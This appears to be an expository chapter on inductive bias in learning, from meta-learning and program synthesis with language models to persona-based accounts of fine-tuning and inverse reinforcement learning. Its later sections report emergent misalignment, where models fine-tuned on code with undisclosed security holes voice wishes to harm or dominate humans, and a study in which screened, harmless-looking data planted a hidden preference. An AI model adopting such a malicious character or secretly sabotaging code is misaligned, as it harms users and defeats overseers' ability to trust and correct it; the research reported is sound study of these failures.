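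For these ten spaces and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, Baxter's theorem requires far more data, about 189,000 tasks and at least 6,400 examples of each. This is partly because the theorem also covers families in which no space fits perfectly, and learners that know each task only from examples. Even so, Baxter suspects that his bound on the number of tasks is very loose. For neural networks, this bound grows with $W$, which was several hundred thousand in his experiment with Peter Bartlett on Japanese characters. Yet features learned from only 400 characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 new ones.

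That experiment is good evidence that a learned space can transfer to new tasks, but characters from one writing system are probably more alike than the wishes of different households. The guarantee also applies only to the average across tasks, so some users could still be poorly served. If the best rule in the learned space for each task has an error of 2% on average, up to one task in ten could still have a best error of 20% or more.

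Unlike a learned restriction, a learned prior can favour some rules without excluding the rest. Suppose the robot divides 99% of the probability equally among the nine rules and 1% equally among the other 234 "and"-rules. By the bound for uneven priors, it needs 53 examples to learn one of the nine, one more than with the restriction, and 131 to learn "large".

### Overhypotheses

Children seem to learn priors of this kind. A child who has learned that balls are round and blocks are square may also notice that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. Psychologists call such a generalisation about generalisations an *overhypothesis*. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) argues that some overhypotheses must be innate but that a learner can acquire the rest.

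The *shape bias* is the tendency to extend a new noun to objects of similar shape. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-old children names for categories defined by shape. The children then favoured shape when they learned names for completely new objects.

In the model of Kemp and colleagues, each category has its own distribution over shapes, and two further parameters describe how these distributions vary. The base distribution $\beta$ gives the overall frequency of each shape, and the number $\alpha$ describes how mixed a typical category is. If the learner has seen one member of a new category, and it had shape $s$, the probability that the next member has the same shape is

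$$\frac{1 + \alpha\beta_s}{1 + \alpha}.$$

Suppose there are ten equally common shapes, so $\beta_s = 0.1$. The probability that a second member of a category has the same shape as the first is 99.6% with $\alpha = 0.005$ and 61% with $\alpha = 0.78$. The learner infers $\alpha$ from the categories it already knows. If nearly all of those were uniform in shape, it can generalise confidently from one example of a new category.

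These two values of $\alpha$ come from *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026), which applied the model to artificial texts describing 32 categories with made-up names, in sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The model inferred the lower value from a version in which each category's shape word stayed the same while its colour and texture words varied. It inferred the higher value from a version in which the feature that stayed the same differed from category to category.

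Cacioli also trained small language models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on these texts to see whether predicting the next word would produce the overhypothesis. When choosing between two shape words for a noun from the training text, the models were right every time. For new nouns, they scored between 50% and 52% on the version with consistent shapes, where guessing would give 50%.

The second result is weaker than it looks. The models had seen no example of the new nouns, so they had no basis for choosing the correct shape. A child with a perfect shape bias would have had no basis either, because knowing that all blickets share a shape does not reveal what that shape is.

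A follow-up test was fairer because it first gave the models one sentence about the new noun. On average, the correct shape word rose from rank 5.65 to rank 4.28 in the models' predictions. However, it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models had mostly become more likely to repeat the word. They also represented all new nouns almost identically, because training had never adjusted the numbers that stand for those words. The study is therefore decent evidence that these models did not form a usable overhypothesis, but it provides little evidence about larger models or more varied text. Cacioli acknowledges that the repetitive sentences may have encouraged shortcuts.

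### Training on tasks instead of examples

*Meta-learning* directly rewards a model for learning quickly, which next-word prediction does not. In a common version, the network adjusts its parameters to fit a few examples of a task, and the training procedure then measures its errors on further examples of the same task. The procedure changes the network's starting parameters to reduce those errors, and repeats this for many tasks. The starting parameters come to act as a prior, because they determine which rules the network can reach from a few examples.

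In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used this approach to give a neural network a prior they had chosen. They meta-trained the network on artificial languages drawn from an explicit Bayesian prior, and it could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples. Cacioli cites related work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who meta-trained a network on many artificial grammars. Their network developed some human-like biases, such as matching a new word to something that does not yet have a name.

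*Meta-inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to goals. Each training task consists of demonstrations by someone with a particular goal, and the learner uses many such tasks to form a prior over reward functions. It can then infer a new person's goal from fewer demonstrations, if that goal resembles the earlier ones.

### Libraries of program parts

A learner that writes programs can learn a better vocabulary for them. DreamCoder, a system Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, looks for fragments that recur in the programs it has already found. It names a fragment and adds it to its library if doing so shortens the whole collection by more than the length of the fragment's definition.

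Suppose ten of the robot's earlier programs contain the conditions "plastic and empty". Replacing the pair with a single term, "clean plastic", removes ten conditions and adds about two for the definition. The intended rule at the bin then has one condition, as does the wrong rule, "plastic", so a preference for short rules no longer favours the wrong one. The robot can still express every rule it could before, so the new term changes the preference bias but not the restriction.

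Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026), in *From Abstraction to Action*, tested whether language models could write such a library themselves. The task came from a game in which one player describes a picture on a grid of hexagons and another draws it. Instructions such as "a blue flower" leave many details unstated, so the model has to work out which tiles the speaker wants coloured. The researchers wrote a library by hand, HexaGen, with 41 functions for shapes, positions and transformations that a model could call from ordinary Python code.

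They scored the drawings with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missing and extra tiles. GPT-5.1 in its high-reasoning setting scored 0.765 when it listed the tiles directly, 0.757 with plain Python and 0.831 with HexaGen. Human players had scored about 0.82 in earlier work. The library made little difference for literal instructions but raised scores by up to 0.21 for more abstract ones.

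To create their own libraries, the models read the training instructions together with the finished pictures. They proposed recurring patterns, wrote functions for them using a few basic drawing commands, and documented the results. Each model built three libraries for each of three ways of presenting the instructions. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Model | Basic commands only | Best self-made variant | HexaGen |
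|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.542 | 0.565 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.371 | 0.441 | 0.512 |

Scores varied widely between the runs behind these averages. One of GPT-5.1's libraries reached 0.816, close to HexaGen's result, while another from the same procedure scored 0.700. In the worse library, the model had written seven of the ten functions as if the hexagonal grid were rectangular. These functions ran without error messages but coloured the wrong tiles.

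A good vocabulary helps a lot, and these models sometimes produced one, but not reliably. The comparison may underestimate the models' ability, because the procedure never let them run a library on a picture and then correct the library. Running the seven faulty functions once would have exposed the problem. Lisha and Tsarfaty also gave the models no solved programs, which DreamCoder relies on, so their result is not evidence against DreamCoder.

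### Why bias is still necessary

Learning the space from data still requires a designer's bias, because the learner needs a family of spaces to choose from. Baxter calls the choice of family the *hyper-bias*. If the family contains only the space of all possible rules, the learner cannot narrow down the rules. If every space in the family lacks good rules for most tasks, more tasks will not help. The ten spaces in the bin example contain only "and"-rules over two features, so none of them includes the rule for a household that wants "plastic or empty, but not both".

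The no-free-lunch argument also applies across tasks. If every rule is equally likely in each task, independently of the others, a learner can infer nothing about the next task from a thousand earlier ones. It has to assume that the tasks are related. Gordon and desJardins write that "a bias shifting system is itself just another bias". They keep the levels of bias separate mainly for convenience. An expert who knows which 50 of 200 features are relevant can then mark those features instead of every relevant rule.

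Baxter replies that a good hyper-bias is often much easier to choose than a good bias. A designer may not know which features of a handwritten character matter, but can still assume that some useful set of features exists and let a neural network find it. This argument is convincing when there are many related tasks to learn from, but writing the hypothesis space by hand may still be better when there are few, or when an expert understands the domain as well as the designers of HexaGen did.

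The choice of training tasks needs as much care as the choice of family. If the robot trains only in homes where size never matters, it will learn to ignore size. Records of earlier tasks can also mislead the robot. If most people throw in half-full bottles when they are in a hurry, it could conclude that "empty" never matters and drop the feature. It would then be unable to learn "plastic and empty", even from someone who sorts every object correctly.

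## Using a pretrained language model as the source of bias

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. This *pretraining* resembles learning from an enormous number of earlier tasks, most of which nobody set deliberately. To predict recipes, legal letters and computer programs, the model has to pick up regularities in them, including regularities in what people usually want. When the model later receives a few examples of something new, these regularities lead it to favour some continuations over others. They therefore act as a bias, although nobody can write it out as a list of rules with probabilities.

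In the bin example, part of this bias could come from recycling instructions that tell people to empty their bottles first. A model trained on many such instructions may favour "plastic and empty" over "plastic and small", even though both fit the bottle, the tub and the jar. It would also be unlikely to guess "plass", a word that hardly anyone uses. Most of this help disappears if the designer describes the same three objects as 11100, 11010 and 01100.

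There are three common ways to use the bias:

- *Prompting.* The designer puts the examples in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model's parameters stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.
- *Fine-tuning.* The designer continues the training on the examples, which changes the parameters.
- *Proposing and checking.* The model writes candidate rules as programs, and ordinary software runs them on the examples.

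### What prompting and fine-tuning favour

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on artificial languages. Each language consists of strings of symbols that follow a hidden grammar. The researchers gave 18 open models up to 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or as training data, without any instructions. They then checked whether the models assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single mistake.

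The scale runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With at most 32 strings in the prompt instead, the averages for the six model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. On languages whose grammars differed from the one in the examples, fine-tuning and prompting performed equally well, and both did well only on the most similar language.

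Ghosh and colleagues compared the biases of prompting and fine-tuning by measuring how improbable the same test strings were under each method. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The two methods therefore favour fairly similar patterns when there are few examples, and less similar ones as the model learns the language better.

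Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected prompting much more than fine-tuning. Prompting did worst with symbols that had barely appeared in pretraining. This supports the suspicion about 11100 and 11010 that what a model infers from a prompt depends partly on whether the examples use familiar vocabulary. But strings of symbols have no purpose, so the study cannot show which human intentions either method favours. The models also had at most 13 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

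*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at numerical functions instead. The prompted models seemed to favour rougher functions than people do, though this contrast is uncertain because the measure is biased towards rough functions. Further training, whether on correct answers or by reinforcement learning, shifted the models' preference towards the functions in the training data.

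### Programming by example since 2024

In 2024, Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis asked whether language models had solved programming by example. According to Singhal and colleagues' summary, they found that pretrained models were often unreliable when given only examples, and that success depended heavily on fine-tuning and on how closely the new tasks resembled familiar ones.

Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, asked language models to write functions that rearrange tables, given an example table before and after the change. GPT-4o scored 79.7% in one attempt, while two systems that search a restricted set of operations, Foofah and Prose, scored 57.1% and 47.3%. Each of these two systems did better on its own benchmark than on the other's, which suggests that their restrictions suited the tasks their designers had in mind. With a list of useful operations and several attempts, GPT-4o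 scored 82.7%.

(These figures are averages of the share of correct entries, so a mostly correct table earns most of the credit. The model could also see the test table while writing the function, though not the right answer. Flash Fill users are in much the same position, since the rest of their column is already in the spreadsheet.)

The rise on ARC-AGI-2 was much larger. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3.0% in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, and the ARC Prize Foundation reported 92.5% in *GPT-5.6 Series* in July 2026. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do with a few demonstrations.

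It is less clear how well these scores measure the ability to infer intentions. A puzzle designer chooses examples that should lead to one accepted answer, whereas a person at a bin may show three objects that fit four different rules. Zhang and Park found that their models often wrote incorrect programs when the examples were ambiguous, even where a human engineer might have understood what was wanted.

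### Stating a rule before writing the program

Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, tested a method that separates guessing the rule from programming it. They used 100 tasks in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another, such as "order the unique elements from largest to smallest". The method has three steps:

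1. The model writes 64 guesses at the rule in plain English.
2. It condenses them into eight.
3. It writes up to eight programs for each of the eight guesses, runs them on the examples, and revises those that fail up to three times.

As the number of examples grew, the method learned new rules at about the same pace as people had in an earlier study. Asking GPT-4o or Codex for a program directly worked considerably worse. The improvement required as many as 257 calls to the model per task.

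The researchers also checked each step separately. The 64 guesses included the correct rule in 46.4% of trials, but the eight summaries included it in only 34.5%, so condensing the list discarded about a quarter of the successes. When both the guesses and the summaries included the correct rule, the final program gave the right answer on the test list 95.9% of the time. When neither included it, the program was still right 37.0% of the time. In some of those trials the model may have found the rule while revising its programs, and in others the program may have been wrong in a way that a single test list did not reveal.

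### LLM-PV

Singhal and colleagues use a related method, LLM-PV (for "propose and verify"), to avoid trying $10^{21}$ strings in search of a ten-character program. It works as follows:

1. Split 200 labelled examples into 100 for proposing and 100 for checking.
2. Show the first 100 to a pretrained language model and ask for a Python program that computes the labels. Repeat this up to five times.
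3. Discard duplicates and programs that fail to run.
4. Run the remaining programs on the other 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest mistakes.

The model never learns how its programs did in the last step. This matters because the second half of the examples then provides an independent test of at most five hypotheses. By the earlier bound for finite spaces, a program that passes all 100 checks has an error of at most

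$$\frac{\ln 5 + \ln 20}{100} \approx 4.6\%$$

with 95% confidence. The size of the programming language no longer appears in the bound.

The difficulty is getting a good program among the five proposals. If each proposal independently has a probability $p$ of having an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the chance that all $k$ proposals miss is $(1-p)^k$. With five proposals, $p$ has to be at least about 45% to keep that chance to 5%. Whether it is that high depends on how strongly pretraining favours the right kind of program.

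Singhal and colleagues tested 13 yes-or-no tasks with inputs of length 100. The tasks included deciding whether a string reads the same backwards, whether two kinds of brackets match up, and whether a 100-digit number is prime. LLM-PV reached 100% accuracy on ten of the tasks when it used GPT-5-Thinking and could run code while working on a proposal. The source of this success is clearest in the parity tasks, which involve deciding whether an odd number of certain digits are 1. The table gives accuracy on new strings.

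| Method | All 100 digits | First 50 digits | Three unknown digits | Ten unknown digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best transformer trained from scratch | 52.2% | 50.6% | 54.3% | 51.3% |
| Best fine-tuned transformer | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5-Thinking, labels only, with code | 99.0% | 88.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, without code | 100% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
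| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, with code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten digits out of 100. If the strings are random, each wrong choice fits any one example with probability 1/2, so the chance that any wrong choice fits 100 examples is less than one in $10^{16}$. The examples are therefore enough to identify the rule if the learner considers only rules of this kind, but trying the choices one by one may take trillions of attempts. A program can avoid this by treating each example as an equation with 100 yes-or-no unknowns and solving the equations together.

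This probably explains why running code made such a difference. Finding the parity of all 100 digits needs no search, and the model did it without running code. When the rule was the parity of ten unknown digits, pretraining could suggest that parity matters and how to look for the digits, but not which digits they were. The figure of five proposals understates how much the model searched, because it could test many ideas before submitting each program.

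Ordinary training failed to generalise even with more data. A transformer with 75 million parameters fitted 100,000 examples of the ten-digit task perfectly but scored 50.7% on new strings. Singhal and colleagues also used GPT-5-Thinking in two automated systems that build conventional machine-learning predictors, and the resulting predictors stayed near chance on most tasks. The same pretrained model was therefore much more useful when its answer had to be a program. This requirement is a restriction bias that suits tasks whose labels come from short programs.

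Most of the tasks are also textbook problems that must have appeared in the model's pretraining data. When Singhal and colleagues added 47 to each number before asking whether it was prime, accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. Accuracy on a task based on SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input, stayed at 50.1%. LLM-PV was competitive on all five ordinary datasets with disguised numbers, but it ranked first among the seven methods on only one. The researchers acknowledge that the method could need many more proposals to find longer or less familiar rules.

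LLM-PV also needs far more examples than a person at a bin is likely to give. With three objects, almost none would be left for checking candidate rules, and the rules "plastic" and "plastic and empty" would both pass. The robot would have to trust the model's preference between them or use that preference to choose a question for the person.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

Developers also use examples of requests and good responses to teach a language model how to behave. The model is supposed to behave equally well in situations that the examples do not cover.

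Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an account of how models generalise from such examples. To predict novels, interviews and forum discussions, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the user sees. For any training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give response $y$ to request $x$. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

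A strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as an approximate form of Bayes' rule. If $z$ is a character, then

$$P(z \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x).$$

The hypotheses are now characters, and pretraining supplies their prior. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99% to a helpful programmer and 1% to a malicious one, and that unrequested security holes appear in 1% of the helpful programmer's answers and 50% of the malicious programmer's. One answer with such a hole raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. The malicious character also behaves badly in conversations unrelated to code.

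Something like this happened in an experiment published in 2025 by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as wanting to harm or dominate humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

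According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. In the controls, it did not arise when the training answers contained secure code, and it largely disappeared when the user asked for insecure code for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the security-course version has nearly the same text as the original but implies a different intent.

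In another, harmless example, a model trained on archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who uses such names is more likely to live in the 19th century. The more obvious lesson, "use old names for birds", fits the training data equally well but would not have changed the model's answer about the number of states.

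There is also evidence from inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's internal signals that were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. These directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

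*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour. These experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning makes use of something the model had already learned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found many stories about villains and domination, though this doesn't prove that the stories created the features.

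The evidence for Bayesian updating itself is weaker. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a test in which a Llama model was given replies written in the voice of a detective, a pirate or a drill sergeant. When no instruction named the role, the model assigned low probability to the opening words, but its predictions improved over the next few dozen tokens. This fits a gradual shift from the Assistant to another character, but it would also happen if the model were only adapting to an unfamiliar style.

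### The same answers to a different request

If training examples are evidence about a character, a designer can change what a model learns from the same answers by changing the requests that precede them. In the programmer example, suppose the user explicitly asks for a security hole and both characters are equally likely to comply. The answer is then no evidence about which character wrote it, and the probability of the malicious character stays at 1%.

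Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) turned this into a training method. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tune on the original answers, and then remove the instruction. In a simple test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the instruction said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

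In another test, half of the fine-tuning answers were in Spanish and half were in French. Without an extra instruction, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the instruction about Spanish only to the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, ways of cheating at tasks, and unusual tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets produced some broad misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it in every case. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code without the instruction.

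These results depend on the content of the instruction. An instruction that described the subtle errors in the code worked, while a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. In a further experiment, a model first learned that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them, so the effect depends on what an instruction means to the model.

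Wichers and colleagues reached similar results in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one test, training rewarded playful and brief answers. When the researchers asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as under ordinary training but learned almost none of the brevity.

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by surprise: if an instruction already makes the training answer likely, there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. This is compatible with the persona account, in which bad behaviour is not evidence of bad character when an instruction explains it. The unusual tastes are harder to explain with the persona account, because liking bad recorder music is little evidence of malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives some malign intent anyway, but do not show why it would.

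Inoculation also has practical limits. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that instruction was not in its training, so the unwanted behaviour had not gone away completely. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour in a model before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. This is a concern because Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produce the behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better.

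### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The insecure-code examples fit at least two rules: "insert security holes into code but otherwise behave well" and "be malicious". All the examples involve code, so a learner cannot use them to tell the two rules apart. The narrow rule has one more condition than the broad one, much as "plastic and empty" has one more than "plastic".

How simple a hypothesis is depends on the vocabulary used to express it, and pretraining has already given the model a way to represent a malicious character. The model is less likely to have a way to represent somebody who sabotages code but is honest about everything else. Marks and colleagues similarly think that training can more easily adapt a character the model can already imitate than build a new mechanism. They compare this with evolution turning the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

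Experiments support the general idea. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes research by Soligo and colleagues, who compared broad and narrow misalignment and argued that the broad kind is easier to produce. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that even the first step of fine-tuning pushed the model towards broad misalignment, and that the push depended on the intent behind the data. Broad misalignment also increased when the researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. This is expected of a learner that compares hypotheses, because bad answers about medicine are evidence against the hypothesis that the character is harmful only when programming.

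*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model on artificial tasks in five domains, then fine-tuned it on bad answers from one domain. The bad behaviour spread further for tasks that the model had mastered. One possible reason is that a mastered task uses the same computations in every domain, so changing them for one domain changes them for all. This explanation does not involve characters. The experiment compared only a few tasks.

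### Limits of the persona account and rival explanations

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. They consider the strict Bayesian version too strong, partly because of an experiment with coin flips. In the experiment, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 got, and the message broke off just before the result. In one version, heads meant answering a probability question and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair, and the pretrained version of the model usually did.

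Training might also produce behaviour that no single character intends. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to play Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both solutions fit the training examples, but only the dishonest Alice is likely to lie about other subjects. Marks and colleagues expect mechanisms like this switch, which belong to no character, to be more likely when a model gets more training after pretraining.

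*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account also does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will explain everything the model does. The account is hard to test because it can attribute almost any surprising result to some suitable character. Its most convincing successes are therefore results like inoculation, where it predicts which small change to the training data will matter.

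Some results do not point to any obvious character. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmless-looking data that they had designed, following earlier studies, to carry a hidden preference. People and language models had screened the data for apparent links to the preference. The share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as the model's favourite leader still rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. A designer who reads the training examples may therefore be unable to tell which hypothesis they favour.

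The same study gives some support to a simpler explanation of emergent misalignment, defended in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues measured how often their model gave unsafe responses to prompts designed to provoke them. The rate rose from 40.75% to 45.40% after training on insecure code and to 47.85% after training on secure code, so bad intent in the code made no visible difference in this model. However, the test did not measure whether the model volunteered harmful views.

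Erosion can explain why almost any fine-tuning might weaken a model's refusals. It explains less well why nearly the same code left the model largely unharmed in the security-course control, and it doesn't explain the bird results at all. The persona account explains both, so it seems the better explanation of those experiments, although erosion could still add to the effect in some models.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuned model may lose some of its ability to keep characters apart, rather than move towards a malicious character. To distinguish these explanations, the paper suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the different answers that its characters give to questionnaires. If the Assistant still becomes malicious while the other characters remain distinct, a change in which character the model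 plays is enough to produce the effect.

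## Inferring a person's goals from demonstrations

A robot watches the person at the bin, who throws in half-full bottles when in a hurry. It could conclude that the person wants such bottles recycled on busy days, or that the person always wants them kept out but makes mistakes when rushed. Both conclusions fit the recordings. To choose between them, the robot needs assumptions about which goals are plausible and how people act on their goals.

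Demonstrations are actions, and an action depends on what the person wants, what they believe and how well they plan. A learner that infers goals therefore needs a second hypothesis space, for the ways a person might turn a goal into actions, and some bias over that space too. This problem hardly arises when the examples are careful labels, because a rule either agrees with a label or does not.

### Planners and reward functions

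Inverse reinforcement learning represents a goal as a *reward function* $R$, which assigns a number $R(s, a)$ to taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $\pi$ be the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever turns the reward function into the policy:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner $p$ covers everything that determines how the person acts on what they want, including foresight, forgetfulness, false beliefs and haste. A pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if it produces the policy they follow. Both of the robot's explanations for the half-full bottles are compatible pairs.

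A robot that only has to imitate the person may not need to separate the two parts. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an inferred reward can be useful for imitation even if it differs from what the person wants. Separating the parts matters when the robot should do what the person intended, even where the person fails to do it.

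### The usual assumption about people

Most methods fix the planner in advance. A common choice is to assume that the person picks a trajectory $\xi$, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions, with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

$$P(\xi \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta R(\xi'))}.$$

Researchers call such a person *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*. The number $\beta \ge 0$ measures how reliably the person picks the better options. If $\beta$ is zero, every trajectory is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the person picks the best one almost every time. (Some methods apply the formula to single actions and replace $R(\xi)$ with the total reward that the person can expect after each action.)

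For example, if the reward is 1 for keeping a half-full bottle out of the bin and 0 for throwing it in, the person keeps it out 50% of the time when $\beta = 0$, 73% when $\beta = 1$ and 95% when $\beta = 3$. The robot can only estimate $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in reward, so it cannot distinguish someone who sorts carefully but cares little about the result from someone who cares a lot but sorts carelessly.

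The formula gives the robot a likelihood to use in Bayes' rule, and it handles occasional slips well but systematic human errors badly. Suppose the robot assumes $\beta = 3$ and sees eight half-full bottles go in, all on busy mornings. Each bottle favours "they want these bottles in when they are in a hurry" over "they want them out" by $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, so all eight together favour it by $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion to 1. The odds grow this large because the formula treats the eight mistakes as independent, although they all have the same cause.

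### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate explain that a learner that knows a person's whole policy, and correctly assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, will infer a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They study how far the inference goes wrong when that assumption is slightly off.

Let $f$ be the planner that the learner assumes and $g$ the person's real one. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The main condition for $f$ to be *$\varepsilon$-robust* to $g$ is that, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

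$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is a distance between reward functions. Simply comparing the numbers would be a poor choice of distance. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the person's preferences as they were, while changing 0.001 to −0.001 can reverse them. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the differences that do not affect the ranking of policies and rescale the rest. Their distance runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies identically.

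They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. (In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person may depart from the standard models before the inference fails, but their method could not tell small errors from large ones.)

For example, a noisily rational person who slightly prefers tea would choose it 50.5% of the time. If a distraction missing from the robot's model lowers this to 49.5%, the robot infers a preference for coffee. The error is then 1, the maximum on the rescaled distance. The person would barely mind getting coffee, though, so a large distance does not always mean a serious loss. The definition also requires a small error for every possible reward function, so it tests the worst case. The result is a good reason to distrust guarantees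 for inferred goals, but it does not establish how large the errors usually are with real people.

More accurate models of human psychology help, but according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers will never realistically remove every error from them. Researchers can also make wrong assumptions about which options the person had, and Rachel Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that this can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, if someone drank ten cups of tea because the coffee machine was broken, a robot that does not know it was broken will infer a strong preference for tea.

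In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. A model of noisy rationality cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A model in which people overvalue immediate rewards might imply that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

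Shah and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans's warning that a wrong model of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly. Checking its predictions may not reveal the problem. Suppose someone rinses bottles on 30 days and takes them all to a recycling depot on the 31st. The theory that they simply enjoy rinsing is right on 30 days. A theory that correctly identifies recycling as the goal but predicts the trip on the 29th day is wrong on two days, so it scores lower.

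### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both a person's goals and their planner, the process that turns those goals into actions. This is true even when the learner already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and so can predict every action perfectly.

Suppose someone always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. Any reward function fits this behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs "tea". The person might love tea, hate it or want something else entirely. The same construction works for any policy, however complicated.

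Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three compatible pairs that are especially easy to construct. They call these pairs degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | The tea drinker |
|---|---|---|
| *Indifferent*: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | has no preference, only a habit |
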